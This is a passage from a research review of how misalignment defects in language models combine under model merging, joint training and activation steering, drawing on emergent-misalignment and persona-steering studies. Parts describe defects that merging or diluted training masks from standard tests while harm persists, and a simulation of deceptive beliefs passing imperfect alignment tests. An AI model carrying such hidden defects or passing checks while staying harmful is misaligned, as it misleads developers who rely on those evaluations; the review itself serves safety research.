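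The narrow harm faded less than the broad misalignment. At a dose of 0.6 on Qwen, the medical adapter kept 10% of its broad misalignment but 37% of its bad medical answers. Across 28 combinations of adapter and dose, Zhou and Rodolà found that broad misalignment had faded significantly more than narrow harm in 22 and significantly less in none. A developer who merges a suspect adapter into a benign model and then checks for broad misalignment may therefore find none, even though the model still gives dangerous medical advice.

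They traced the difference to redundancy. When they deleted a random 40% of the numbers in an adapter without merging it with another, 20 to 30% of the narrow harm remained, but at most about 10% of the broad misalignment did. Deleting the smallest numbers had much less effect. On Qwen, keeping only the largest quarter of the numbers preserved 74% of the broad misalignment, while keeping a random quarter preserved none.

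The merging rule affected how fast the defect faded. Plain averaging was among the rules that preserved the most of it, along with DARE, which deletes changes at random and scales up the rest. In this comparison, at a dose of 0.9 on Qwen, averaging kept 85% of the broad misalignment, while TIES kept only 48%. TIES also removed more of the behaviour the adapters were trained for, although it is meant to preserve each parent's skills. By a dose of 0.5, the defect had practically gone under every rule.

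Norm-matching does not seem to have caused the result. Merging with a mathematics adapter without norm-matching gave the same order, with broad misalignment fading first. A 10% share of a retrieval adapter that made the model strongly aligned removed both kinds of harm at once, so the order in which they faded could not be compared.

The scoring was also reasonably robust. Changing the judge's cut-offs for alignment and coherence never reversed the ordering. On 621 answers, the judge's agreement with a second judge from another developer was κ = 0.79, where κ measures agreement beyond chance and 1 is perfect. Its agreement with one human rater was κ = 0.80, though on only 62 answers.

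Zhou and Rodolà also looked at an ability that neither parent had to any great extent. An activation oracle is an adapter trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity. One oracle was trained to classify that activity, and another to answer questions about the other model's instructions. A third, trained on both tasks together, could also work out a secret word that the other model had been trained to conceal, though the oracle hadn't been trained to do this. It succeeded 23.7% of the time. Neither single-task oracle exceeded 9.5%, and merges of the two scored between 6.2% and 12.6%.

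No choice of mixing weights could have closed the gap. The best combination of the parents' changes reproduced only 37% of the jointly trained oracle's change on one base model and 30% on another, measured by squared size. The missing part was useless by itself, but gradually adding it back to the best combination restored the full ability almost linearly.

If value defects behave in the same way, merging could not create a defect that appears only when a model trains on two datasets together. The evidence comes from a single skill in one family of oracles, but it does show that joint training and merging combine two influences differently, and that an interaction found with one may be absent with the other.

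### Do two half-doses show synergy?

Merging the misaligned medical and financial adapters at equal weights on Qwen produced about 95% of the full effect, while merging the medical adapter at half weight with a benign one produced 1%. If the harms simply added up, the financial adapter at half weight would have to supply the other 94%, so the two misaligned adapters appear to have very strong synergy.

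The financial half-dose matters here, because the financial adapter is the more robust of the two. Zhou and Rodolà plot its decline but do not state its value at half strength. They do report that at a dose of 0.75, with a random adapter as partner, it kept 87% of its broad misalignment on Qwen and 60% on Llama. The medical adapter kept 38% and 36%. At half strength the financial adapter should keep no more than it did at 0.75. (A caption in the paper gives the dose in this test as 0.5, but that would not change the upper limit.)

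If the two adapters also cause about equal misalignment when whole, simple addition predicts that the Llama merge would keep at most 61%, but it kept 92%. On Qwen the prediction is at most 88%, and the merge kept 95%. That 7-point margin is too small to rely on, because replacing a random partner with a benign one changed the medical adapter's figure by 13 points. The synergy is therefore fairly well supported on Llama, but its size on Qwen could be anywhere from slight to very large.

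Alternatively, the benign partner may actively correct the model, as the retrieval adapter did, in which case the 1% would not measure the effect of halving alone. As a control, Zhou and Rodolà scaled the adapter down without any partner. They report a result in the same direction but give no figures. Their deletion test is a rough substitute. Keeping a random half of an adapter's numbers, without scaling them up, is equivalent to halving the whole adapter and adding random noise of the same size as the halved adapter. This left 1% of the broad misalignment on both base models. Halving the adapter therefore seems to remove nearly all of the broad misalignment without help from a benign partner, although the noise may have contributed.

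The choice of scale matters here too, because on the log-odds scale the result depends on the base model's own rate of misaligned answers. Suppose each adapter gives 30% misaligned answers at full strength, so that a half-dose gives 0.3% and the merge of two gives 28.5%. If the base model's rate is 0.1%, a half-dose triples the odds, and two should give about 0.9%, so the merge is strongly synergistic. If the base model's rate is 0.001%, each half-dose multiplies the odds by about 300, and two should give about 47%, so the same merge is antagonistic. The base model in these experiments gave no misaligned answers, but samples of around a thousand answers are too small to distinguish a rate of 0.1% from one of 0.001%.

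On the log-fitness scale, the answer again depends on the selection rule. With the earlier cut-off rule set at 5%, each half-dose passes easily but the merge fails, so ε is about −2.2, a very strong synergy.

### One defect or two

All of this assumes that the medical and financial adapters carry different defects. If they carry the same one, the result has a simpler explanation than synergy. Merging the medical adapter with a copy of itself would preserve 100% of its misalignment at any ratio, because the two proportions always add up to 1.

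Geneticists use "epistasis" for interactions between changes at different sites and "dominance" for interactions between two copies of the same gene, one from each parent. If two copies of a harmful version lower fitness by s and one copy lowers it by hs, then h measures dominance. A version with h near zero is recessive, meaning a single copy does almost no harm. The medical adapter has an h of about 0.01 if half strength is treated as one copy and harm is measured by misaligned answers instead of fitness.

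The mixing data fit this reading well. If the two adapters made exactly the same change, the total dose would be 1 at every ratio and misalignment would stay at 100%. It stayed between 83% and 96%, with no clear trend. Judging by how misalignment fell when the medical adapter was mixed with a benign one, those rates correspond to an effective dose of 0.92 to 0.98, so the financial adapter almost completely replaced the missing part of the medical one. Two distinct defects that reinforced each other could produce the same numbers, but there is no particular reason to expect them to keep misalignment so steady across ratios.

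*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) also gives direct evidence that these defects overlap. Nadaf measured how the published medical, financial and extreme-sports adapters for Qwen2.5-14B each shifted the model's internal activity. The three shifts pointed in nearly the same direction, with a similarity of 0.90, compared with 0.11 for random adapters of matching size. Training on bad financial advice also made the model favour misaligned answers to medical questions, and training on bad medical advice had a similar but weaker effect on financial questions.

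The overlap was less complete in the smaller Qwen model that Haseeb and Tahir examined, where the medical model's shared attention heads could only partly replace the financial model's.

Other defects may be more distinct. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports a test on two copies of Olmo-3.1-32B, one trained on insecure code and the other on bad medical advice. Removing the medical model's own misalignment direction from its activations made it less misaligned, but removing the insecure-code model's direction made it more misaligned. Merging these two models would test epistasis better than merging the medical and financial adapters.

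A single shared defect could also explain why adapters sometimes interact antagonistically. As a control for an experiment on joint training, Nadaf added together four adapters, each trained on harmful data from a different domain. The merge raised the probability of misaligned answers less than three of the four adapters each did alone. If all four push the model in one direction, the first may already produce most of the possible effect. The same defects would then look synergistic at half doses, where the response is steep, and antagonistic at full doses, where it has levelled off. His measure is not very specific to misalignment, though, because training on a mixture of harmless data raised it almost as much.

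The distinction matters for purging because swapping parts between parent models cannot remove a defect that both parents have at the same site. On present evidence, the most striking case of apparent synergy between value defects is more likely to be dominance, which would not give recombination the advantage that Kondrashov's hypothesis requires.

### Masked defects

A medical adapter at half strength is a masked defect. A developer who selects models by their answers to general questions cannot tell a model with this adapter from a clean one.

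Recessive genes show how much difference this can make. In a large, randomly mating population with two copies of each gene, a fatal recessive mutation settles at a frequency of √μ, where μ is the rate at which new copies arise. If μ is one in 10,000, that frequency is 1%, and nearly all the copies are in healthy carriers. If one copy were fatal, the frequency would be only one in 10,000, because every new copy would disappear with its first carrier.

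When two carriers of a recessive gene have children, a quarter of the children, on average, inherit two copies and show its full effect. Taking a plain average of two models can't strengthen a defect in this way, because the defect is never stronger in the average than in the worse parent. If both parents have the defect at half strength, so does their average.

Misalignment could return in at least two other ways. If a half-dose carrier is merged equally with a full-strength carrier, the merged model's dose is 0.75. The medical adapter's curve implies that this model would show about 51% of the original misalignment on Qwen or 30% on Llama. If someone adds the task vectors of two half-dose carriers at full strength, as MergeAlign does with its two vectors, the dose would return to 1. These are predictions from the first-generation curves, and Zhou and Rodolà did not merge their merged models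 again.

Strong suppression can hide both broad misalignment and narrow harm. When the retrieval adapter made up a tenth of the merge, the model showed neither, even though the misaligned adapter was still present at nine-tenths of its strength. A developer would probably count this merge as a complete success. It is unknown whether the harm would return if a later merge diluted the retrieval adapter, but the change that caused it would still be in the model.

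### Parents that contradict each other

The misaligned adapters gave similar answers to general questions and merged smoothly. Gilestro studied the opposite case, where two parent models have learned contradictory answers to the same questions.

He began with two copies of a small trained image classifier. He trained both on the same images but gave some classes different labels in each copy. As the share of relabelled classes rose, the accuracy of the averaged network fell from 0.97 to 0.03. Rearranging the hidden units before averaging made almost no difference here, although it removed nearly all the damage when he averaged two networks that had learned the same task from different random starts.

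Long separate training did not cause the same harm. Gilestro gave two copies of a network different classes to learn and a different format for their inputs, then trained them for up to 6.4 times as long as the original had been trained. Each copy forgot the other's classes and scored about 0.50 on the full set. The model made by averaging the two copies scored 0.955.

He found the same pattern in language models. He taught two adapters opposite answers to ambiguous requests, such as a request to sort a list that didn't specify the direction. Each parent scored between 0.23 and 0.25 on these questions when graded by its own convention, while the merges scored 0.02, 0.12 and 0.16 in three training runs. But when he trained adapters on unrelated tasks for twelve passes through the data instead of one, the merged model's score rose from 0.76 to 0.95. By contrast, Horoi, Wolf and colleagues (2025)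 reported in *From Memorization to Parameter Interference* that models overtrained on specialist tasks merge worse, so the improvement he saw may depend on the tasks or the merging method.

A contradictory merge resembles a hybrid that carries two incompatible versions of one gene and does worse than either parent. This is again an effect at a single site. Synergy between separate sites would require changes that are harmless alone but damaging together. Biologists call the extreme form of this synergy a Bateson–Dobzhansky–Muller incompatibility, and it is one way populations become separate species. Gilestro designed the long-training experiment with image classifiers to see whether such incompatibilities would arise without any contradiction, and found none. This is some evidence against strong synergy between separately learned changes, although the changes were skills rather than value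 defects.

He then asked whether a developer could predict the damage before merging. He built 39 pairs of language-model adapters by running each of 13 training conditions three times. The conditions differed in how much the parents contradicted each other, how much training data they shared and how long they had trained apart. He measured damage by comparing the merged model with an ideal in which the right parent answered each question.

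Merging tended to do more damage when the parents more often gave different answers to the same test questions, with a rank correlation of 0.45. Counting only confident disagreements raised the correlation only to 0.46. When he predicted each condition from the others, it was still between 0.35 and 0.40. Disagreement is a useful predictor but leaves most of the variation unexplained, and he had too few pairs to show that it was significantly better than the alternatives.

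One alternative was the cosine similarity between the parents' weight changes, which is 1 when the changes point in the same direction. In an early set of pairs, it looked like the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.60. More similar changes went with worse merges. But the parents with similar changes had trained on the same prompts, often with contradictory answers. When Gilestro added pairs that shared prompts and agreed on the answers, the correlation fell to 0.03.

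Abdollahpoorrostam, Dimitriadis and colleagues (2026), in *Model soups need only one ingredient*, found the reverse in about 2,400 pairs of image models. Pairs with more similar weight changes merged better. All the models had learned the same task with the same labels, so similar weight changes could not be a sign that two models contradicted each other. The link may also be partly due to their merging rule, which uses cosine similarity to decide how much of the two models' weight changes to keep. *Demystifying Mergeability* concludes more generally that what predicts a good merge depends on the merging method and on the tasks the models have learned.

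A disagreement test would be misleading for value defects, because it predicts how much of the parents' behaviour a merge will lose, whether that behaviour is good or bad. Two parents with the same defect will agree on many harmful answers, so they would score as a good match, and the merge would keep the defect. A misaligned parent and a clean one will often disagree and so score as a poor match, although their merge is most likely to lose the misalignment.

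## Experiments that combine defects by training or steering

Researchers can also combine harmful tendencies without merging models. They can train one model on several kinds of harmful data, or steer it by adding vectors to its activations (the numbers it computes internally). Steering lets them set the strength of each vector exactly. But it doesn't change the model's weights, so a merged model can't inherit a steered tendency, and joint training produces a single model with no separate parents. Researchers can therefore use these experiments to study how harmful tendencies interact, but can learn almost nothing from them about how merging would redistribute those tendencies.

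### A direction shared by several defects

According to Nadaf, Anna Soligo and colleagues found in 2025 that training on different harmful datasets shifts a model's activations in nearly the same direction. Nadaf asked whether that direction exists before any harmful training. He ran the same answers through an ordinary chat model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, twice, once after an instruction describing the writer as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the writer as careful. Because the answers were identical, the difference in activations came from the description of the writer.

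He did this for medicine, finance, sports and code, and for each subject kept the four main directions of difference from a 5,120-dimensional space. The four sets overlapped by 0.51, on a scale where identical sets score 1 and random ones score below 0.001. He calls the shared part a persona subspace. He interprets this to mean that the model already represents what kind of author is writing, and that harmful data about one subject is evidence that the author is reckless about everything.

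Removing the subspace from the model's activations throughout training on risky financial advice lowered the share of broadly misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. Removing the same number of random directions left it at 27.5%. But the model also failed to learn the bad financial advice, so the procedure may have stopped it from playing any bad character. When Nadaf removed the subspace from a model that was already misaligned, only about a third of the misalignment disappeared, so the subspace, though important, is probably not the whole defect.

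He then added the subspace's leading direction to the activations of the original, well-behaved model. The dose here is the added vector's length as a fraction of the activations' typical length.

| Dose | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned answers | 0.0% | 0.3% | 5.6% | 19.8% | 45.4% |
| Rise since the previous dose, in percentage points | | 0.3 | 5.3 | 14.2 | 25.6 |
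| Factor by which the odds rose | | | 20 | 4.2 | 3.4 |

Random vectors of the same length produced no misaligned answers at any of these doses.

A dose of 0.15 produces a rate of 0.3%, so simple addition predicts 0.6% for two doses together. The actual rate is 45.4%, which is very strong synergy on the rate scale. Halving the dose removed more than 99% of the effect, much as halving the medical adapter did in Zhou and Rodolà's merges. A response this steep can therefore occur without a merge or a second defect.

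A plausible reason is that the model's normal margin in favor of an aligned answer varies by question. A small dose changes the answer only on the few questions where the margin is narrow. A larger dose changes most of the answers, leaving few for further doses to change. Combining equal doses would therefore be synergistic at first and antagonistic near the ceiling. On the rate scale, the combination must eventually become antagonistic, because two doses that each gave more than 50% would have a predicted total above 100%.

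Nadaf's usable data stop before that point. At a dose of 0.5, only 4.7% of the answers were coherent, and 87% of those were misaligned. Taken at face value, the misalignment rate rose by 26 points in the step up to 0.3, then by about 10 points for each further 0.05 up to 0.5, so the curve had begun to flatten.

On the log-odds scale, the curve began flattening much earlier. Each additional 0.05 of dose multiplied the odds of a misaligned answer by less than the one before, although the factor of 20 depends on about two misaligned answers out of 700 at the lower dose. As with the merged adapters, whether the doses are synergistic or antagonistic on this scale depends on how often the original model misbehaves. Two doses of 0.15 are synergistic if it misbehaves in more than about one answer in 90,000, and antagonistic if it misbehaves less often.

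Nadaf saw no misaligned answers in 400 from the unsteered model, but a sample that small can miss rare ones. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to a smaller Qwen model. It complied with 1.6% of them when it gave each only its most likely response, but after 10,000 tries per request it had complied at least once with 63.9%. Ordinary questions should draw fewer harmful answers than these requests did, but the unsteered model may still give some at a rate too low to show up in 400 answers.

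### Same direction, different sites

Steering never touches the weights, so it cannot show whether two doses correspond to changes at one site (dominance) or at different sites (epistasis).

Suppose that six rounds of fine-tuning each altered a different layer, and each moved the activations by 0.05 along the shared direction. If the movements added up, any three changes would produce 0.3% misaligned answers and all six would produce 45.4%. The changes would be separately heritable, with strong synergy on the rate scale, and a part-swapping merge could pass them to different children. Kondrashov's mechanism can therefore work on defects that share a direction in the activations, though a shared location in the weights would obstruct it.

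The locations also seem to overlap, which is evidence against the hypothesis. Nadaf cites a 2025 paper by Daniel Arturi and colleagues, who found that different narrow tasks change overlapping parts of the weight space. In the small models that Haseeb and Tahir studied, any two of the three shared seven of their ten highest-ranked attention heads.

Some of the similarity may also have little to do with values. *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tracked the activations of four models along seven directions, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. One combination of the seven accounted for 78.6% of the variation across 48 training runs. But in two of the models, training on harmless mathematics problems moved the activations the same way as training on bad medical advice, though not as far. Two runs that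 moved a Llama model equally far along the main axis gave 4.0% and 29.2% misaligned answers, so a model's position on a shared axis is an incomplete measure of how much of a defect it has.

The choice of datasets probably also exaggerates the overlap, because the standard medical, financial and sports datasets all consist of advice. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) crossed those three subjects with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarising) to make twelve harmful datasets. Misalignment depended more on whether the test and the training shared a task than on whether they shared a subject. A defect learned from bad medical advice may therefore be nearly the same as one learned from bad financial advice, but differ more from one learned from bad summaries. A wider test could use some of the 41 datasets that *Not All Misalignment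 Is Alike* (2026) lists as reported by earlier work to cause broad misalignment.

### Training on four kinds of harmful data at once

Nadaf also tested whether a fixed amount of harmful data does more damage when it covers more subjects. Each full training run used about 230,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The joint run divided them equally among insecure code, bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice on extreme sports.

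His main readout was the probability the model assigned to prewritten misaligned answers to unrelated questions. He measured it in nats, a logarithmic unit in which a rise of one multiplies the probability by about 2.7. The full margin is the rise for the misaligned answers minus the rise for prewritten aligned answers. Both readouts can register changes too small to alter what the model writes.

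The joint run reached 128.2 nats. Four separate runs, each on one subject with a quarter as much data, gave 108.6, 117.9, 122.8 and 122.9 nats, or 472.2 in all. That sum is a poor baseline for the joint run because the readout was close to its ceiling before Nadaf combined anything. Quadrupling the medical data, for example, raised its figure only from 117.9 to 120.8. The gap between 128.2 and 472.2 is therefore weak evidence that the four kinds of data are antagonistic.

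He therefore compared the joint run with a merge that added the four separate adapters at full strength. The merge is subject to the same ceiling but includes no joint training. As a second control, he trained a model jointly on four harmless datasets of the same total size to test whether variety alone had an effect.

| Rise compared with the original model, in nats | Misaligned answers (main readout) | Aligned answers | Full margin |
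|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training on four harmful datasets | 128.2 | 83.9 | 44.4 |
| Merge of four separately trained harmful adapters | 115.6 | 62.1 | 53.5 |
| Joint training on four harmless datasets | 115.2 | 77.2 | 38.0 |

On the main readout, joint training exceeded the merge by 12.6 nats (95% interval 9.3 to 16.0) and the harmless mixture by 13.0 nats. The effect is reliable but small, about a quarter of the threshold Nadaf set in advance for an important effect.

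On the full margin the sign reverses, and joint training falls 9.2 nats below the merge (interval −12.9 to −5.4). Every kind of training also made the aligned answers more probable, for reasons Nadaf could not identify, and the merge raised their probability least. He chose the main readout before the experiment, so he did not pick it for its favourable result. But a model's answer depends on how the alternatives compare, which favours using the full margin. The comparison with harmless data is more robust, since the harmful mixture stays ahead by 6.3 nats on the full margin.

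The models' written answers did not resolve the question. A judge rated 26.9% of them misaligned after joint training on the four harmful datasets and 1.0% after training on the harmless ones. The average for a single harmful subject was 15.4%, and the difference from 26.9% could easily be chance (p = 0.15). The two methods also differed on which combinations were worst. A mixture of only code and finance reached 41.0%, although the main readout had shown no interaction for that pair.

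Nadaf concludes that spreading harmful data over more subjects increases misalignment. This is a reasonable but fragile reading of his main readout, and it concerns one model. It also isn't evidence of epistasis, because the extra 12.6 nats arose from data that the model learned together, so there are no separate changes for recombination to shuffle. The merge is a closer analogue of combining inherited defects, and its effect was sub-additive.

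Equal amounts of harmful training data can produce different amounts of misalignment. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that some harmful examples cause much more misalignment than others, and that the worst examples differ from model to model. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, found that broad misalignment appears late in training, after a model has nearly finished learning the narrow task. A quarter of the data might therefore produce much less than a quarter of the defect. Only 2 of the 12 open models they tested consistently became broadly misaligned, which is another reason not to generalise from one model.

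### Diluting harmful data with harmless data

Merging a misaligned adapter with a benign one in equal proportion removed nearly all of its broad misalignment. Mixing the training data has a much weaker effect. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), adding unrelated chat data to the harmful medical, financial and sports datasets slightly reduced misalignment for some of these subjects but did not eliminate it for any. Merging probably works better because averaging weakens every change to the weights, whereas a model trained on both kinds of data can fully learn from both.

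*How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (2025) uses a more systematic design, varying the share of correct examples in GPT-4o's training data from 10% to 90% in coding, finance, health or law. This can show how the effect changes with the proportion of incorrect examples, but not how two defects interact, because the correct examples are harmless.

Diluting harmful training data with harmless data sometimes hides misalignment from standard tests without removing it. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports training GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on recipes, of which 10%, 20% or 30% were harmful. All the harmful recipes were for fish dishes, and all the harmless ones were for other dishes. Neither model gave any misaligned answers to general questions at any of these proportions. When the questions contained cues related to the harmful recipes, misaligned answers appeared, and they became more frequent as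 the harmful share rose.

Askin and colleagues found that retraining a misaligned model on aligned data from almost any of their twelve combinations of subject and task brought misalignment close to zero, whichever task had caused it. However, their test questions measured the model's behaviour, so they may not show whether retraining also removed the underlying change that caused the misalignment.

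Nadaf used steering to look for such hidden remnants. He edited a model's weights to remove the persona subspace, then added the direction back to the activations at increasing doses. If the edit had removed the tendency, reviving it should have taken a larger dose than in the unedited model, but it took the same dose, 0.15. By the definitions used for populations, the edit at most masked the tendency.

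### Steering two traits at once

Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) ran the largest survey of pairs in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*. They made a steering vector for each of 19 general traits, including evil, sycophancy, humour and conscientiousness, and added every possible pair to Qwen3-8B. They applied both vectors at the same layer and at a strength of 2.5, the highest in the study. Another model scored each trait from 0 to 100.

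A trait's loss is its highest score when steered alone minus its score when steered as part of a pair. A pair is constructive if both traits score at least 50 when steered together and neither loses more than 20 points. It is dominant if one trait scores at least 50 while the other loses more than 20. It is destructive if both lose more than 20. Zeng and colleagues also separated natural traits, which the model shows strongly without steering, from steerable ones, which it shows only when steered.

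| Pair | Constructive | Dominant | Destructive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two natural traits | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| One natural, one steerable | 26 | 22 | 0 |
| Two steerable traits | 35 | 45 | 40 |
| All 171 pairs | 64 | 67 | 40 |

All the destructive pairs combine traits that the model does not normally show. Several pair evil with anger, sarcasm or sycophancy. At first sight this suggests that bad traits are often antagonistic and that the good traits a model normally shows are robust.

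The design could hardly have detected synergy, though. A trait that scores 90 alone can gain at most 10 points from a partner but can lose 90, and none of the three categories is for gains. Finding synergy would require steering both traits weakly, in the range where Nadaf's curve is steep. Scoring the traits separately could also miss harm from the combination. An assistant that both invents facts and flatters its user may do more damage than either habit alone, even if neither score rises.

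The scores also do not measure departure from an additive prediction. A steering vector often affects more than its own trait. In *PERSONA* (2026), a vector for nervousness raised the nervousness score by 83.8 points and the carelessness score by 15.4. An additive prediction for carelessness in that pair would have to include the 15.4 points, but S leaves such contributions out.

The collapse of a harmful trait also doesn't show that good values have returned. The categories depend only on trait scores, and an incoherent reply can score low on both traits. In *Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction*, Chia, Wong and Pan (2026) found that steering towards even one harmful trait at a strength of 2.0 made their models incoherent. To combine up to eight traits, they had to remove the parts of each steering vector that lay outside the model's usual range of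 activations. The resulting models behaved harmfully towards users in crisis. But Chia and colleagues compared them only with unsteered models, not with models steered towards one trait, so we don't know whether the traits strengthened or weakened each other.

At a dose of 0.5, the rate of misaligned answers from Nadaf's model fell to about 5% because almost none of its answers were coherent, so the drop does not show that the model became better aligned.

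Overdosing may explain some of the destructive pairs. Their two vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.24, compared with 0.13 in constructive pairs and −0.02 in dominant ones. If the vectors are equally long, their sums are 1.57, 1.50 and 1.40 times the length of one vector, so the destructive pairs would have pushed the activations furthest. These differences are small, and averages can hide large variation between pairs, but *ORBIT* (2026) gives a similar account of why adding steering vectors is unreliable. Vectors that point in similar directions overshoot, opposed ones partly cancel, and a long vector can overwhelm a short one, which would look like dominance. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that they did not try random vectors of matching length, so we cannot tell whether sycophancy in particular weakens evil or any push of that size would.

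Weaker or more careful combinations sometimes preserve both traits. *SYNC* (2026) describes the results of simple methods in earlier work as mixed, and cites one case in which a summed vector preserved both behaviours. The 40 destructive pairs are therefore poor evidence that harmful traits work against each other at ordinary strengths.

### How the signs compare

| Combination | Scale | Result |
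|---|---|---|
| Two doses of 0.15 along one direction (Nadaf) | Rate of misaligned answers | Strongly synergistic |
| Two further steps of 0.05 from a dose of 0.20 (Nadaf) | Log-odds of a misaligned answer | Slightly antagonistic |
| Merge of four adapters at full strength (Nadaf) | Log probability of misaligned answers | Strongly antagonistic, near the readout's ceiling |
| Joint training compared with that merge (Nadaf) | Log probability of misaligned answers | 12.6 nats higher |
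| The same comparison (Nadaf) | Full margin | 9.2 nats lower |
| 171 pairs of traits at the highest strength (Zeng and colleagues) | Score for each trait | One or both suppressed in 107 pairs; synergy barely detectable |

Much of the disagreement arises because some measurements started closer to their ceilings than others. If that is generally true of value defects, the sign of their interaction means little unless the dose is stated.

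That would be a problem for Kondrashov's hypothesis. Weight averaging produces the weak doses at which synergy is easiest to find, but it destroys the variation that selection needs. Part-swapping preserves the variation but delivers defects at full strength, closer to the ceiling. The conflict may be less serious than this suggests, because synergy also appears at somewhat higher doses. Two doses of 0.25 gave 19.8% misaligned answers each, so addition predicts about 40% at 0.5. Of the few coherent answers at 0.5, 87% were misaligned.

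None of the scales in the table is log fitness. With the earlier cut-off rule set at 5%, two doses of 0.15 would be synergistic, but two doses of 0.20 would be antagonistic because the model would already fail after the first dose.

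## What happens over generations, and whether selection sees the defect

Purging takes many rounds of merging models and keeping some of the results, and it works only if a defect affects which models people keep. Few researchers have followed language models through more than one round of merging, and no known study has counted value defects over those rounds.

### Six generations of merging

Gilestro ran the fullest experiment of this kind. He started three lineages from one small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, and stored each lineage's changes in an adapter. In every generation, each lineage learned one of six skills from a public dataset: judging whether one sentence follows from another, answering science questions, choosing the sensible ending to a passage, finding answers in a text, answering yes/no questions, and working out what a pronoun refers to. For each child, he trained the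 parent's adapter further on 300 examples of the new skill and 150 of the old ones. The lineages learned the skills in different orders, so at first a partner had skills that a lineage lacked, but by the sixth generation it had none.

Each merge averaged two adapters, weighted 50/50, 30/70 or 70/30, whichever did best on practice questions. Gilestro compared several rules for when to merge, with three training runs per rule.

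| Rule | Final accuracy over the six skills |
|---|---|
| Never merge | 0.796 |
| Merge only if the result beats the unmerged parent | 0.792 |
| Merge through generation 2, then stop | 0.793 |
| Always merge with the lineage's own ancestor from three generations back | 0.66 |
| Always merge with another lineage | 0.27 |

For three generations, lineages that had to merge with another lineage did about as well as lineages that never merged. Their accuracy then fell from 0.65 to 0.27, and they lost even the skills they had been trained on. Lineages that could choose whether to merge led at the start, by 0.68 to 0.60, but the lead disappeared. They turned down 44% of merges in the first generation and all of them in the last. Lineages made to stop merging after generation 2 did equally well, so the advantage of optional over compulsory merging probably came from stopping early rather than from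 picking good merges.

Gilestro suspected that conflicting conventions caused the collapse, because one dataset used "yes" or "no" as answers where another used "1" or "2". He reran the experiment with the conflicting pair in either the first two generations or the last two. Accuracy collapsed from generation 5 in the first case and from generation 4 in the second, before the conflicting pair was introduced. The timing must depend on something else that grows over the generations. It could be the amount of training an adapter has had or the number of skills it holds, but the experiment could not separate the two.

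This experiment measured skills, not values. In the main version, every lineage had exactly one successor, so there was no selection. Gilestro then added selection by replacing the worst lineage after each generation with a copy of the best. Never merging finished at 0.804 and optional merging at 0.793, so selection did not turn the early lead into a lasting one. Selection had very little variation to act on, because there were only three lineages and averaging made them more alike. The result is therefore weak evidence for or against Kondrashov's mechanism, but it suggests that repeated averaging can ruin a model before selection has had time to remove anything.

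Merging a model with an ancestor may be more useful for values than for skills. An ancestor from three generations back cannot have any defect that arose since, whereas a contemporary from another lineage can have the same recent defects, especially if fine-tuning tends to push models the same way. Averaging with the ancestor would halve the strength of each recent defect, and a part-swapping merge would leave out about half of them. Either merge would also lose some of the recent skills, and defects older than the ancestor would remain.

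### When selection ignores or rewards a defect

The Price equation, a standard result in evolutionary theory, separates the effect of selection from that of inheritance. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, derives it for any measurable trait. If n is the number of defects in a model, w its fitness and w̄ the average fitness, then

change in average n = Cov(w/w̄, n) + average change from parent to child

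The second term is measured among the parents that selection favours. If each child acquires U new defects on average, and merging does not change the expected number it inherits, this term is U. The covariance must then reach −U to stop defects from accumulating, and it is negative only if models with more defects leave fewer descendants. That depends on the selection rule, not on how much harm the defects do.

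Suppose two defects are strongly synergistic in their true effects. A model is worth 1 to its users with neither defect, 0.9 with either one and 0.6 with both. Each defect starts in half the models, independently of the other, so the average value is 0.85. Developers keep models according to a test score, without measuring this value. Each defect multiplies a model's chance of being kept by the same factor whether or not the other is present.

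| Effect of each defect on the chance of being kept | Frequency of each defect after ten rounds | Average true value after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Lowers it by a tenth | 25.9% | 0.93 |
| None | 50% | 0.85 |
| Raises it by a fifth | 86.1% | 0.68 |

The harm is equally synergistic in all three rows. But ε on the log-fitness scale is zero in each, so shuffling has no effect.

Recombination can even help a rewarded defect spread. Suppose either defect raises a model's chance of being kept by a fifth, and having both adds nothing more. Then ε is negative, as Kondrashov's hypothesis requires. After two rounds, each defect reaches 54.2% of models with full shuffling between rounds, compared with 54.1% without. The difference is small, but the mechanism that purges harmful mutations is here spreading the defects.

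In a small population, the frequency of a defect that has no effect on the score still changes by chance. If one model in a pool of 20 has the defect, there is a one in 20 chance that all of them eventually will, after which no merge within the pool can remove it. New defects of this sort also raise the average number per model by U each generation.

A defect can also spread because it came with a useful skill. Copying a model that does well at mathematics also copies its hidden faults. Unlike copying, a merge that swaps parts between models can separate the skill from the defect if they are in different parts of the network. But selection does not then favour the child without the defect, so merging slows the spread without eliminating the defect.

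Masking also makes a defect neutral, as with the half-strength medical adapter on general questions. A trait can become hidden over generations even without merging. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) gave a trait to three copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, then trained ten successive generations from each, with every model learning from its predecessor's output. The original three showed the trait in every answer. The rate fell to 55.6% after one generation and 21.1% after ten, so each generation after the first lost about a tenth of the remaining rate. When Vo and colleagues removed the default system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation, the tenth generation never showed the trait, though its internal activity still leaned in the trait's direction on every prompt. A developer who tested only that generation's answers without the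 system prompt could not have selected against the trait.

### Alignment tests as selection

In *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, Eicher (2026) simulated what happens when developers select for good values with an imperfect test. Each model holds a fixed number of beliefs. Each belief has a true value and an alignment signal, which is its contribution to the test score, and the two have a correlation of ρ. A deceptive belief has a negative value but a positive signal. Models with higher scores leave more copies, and true value affects reproduction only through its correlation with the signal.

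With normally distributed values and signals, the expected share of deceptive beliefs at the start is

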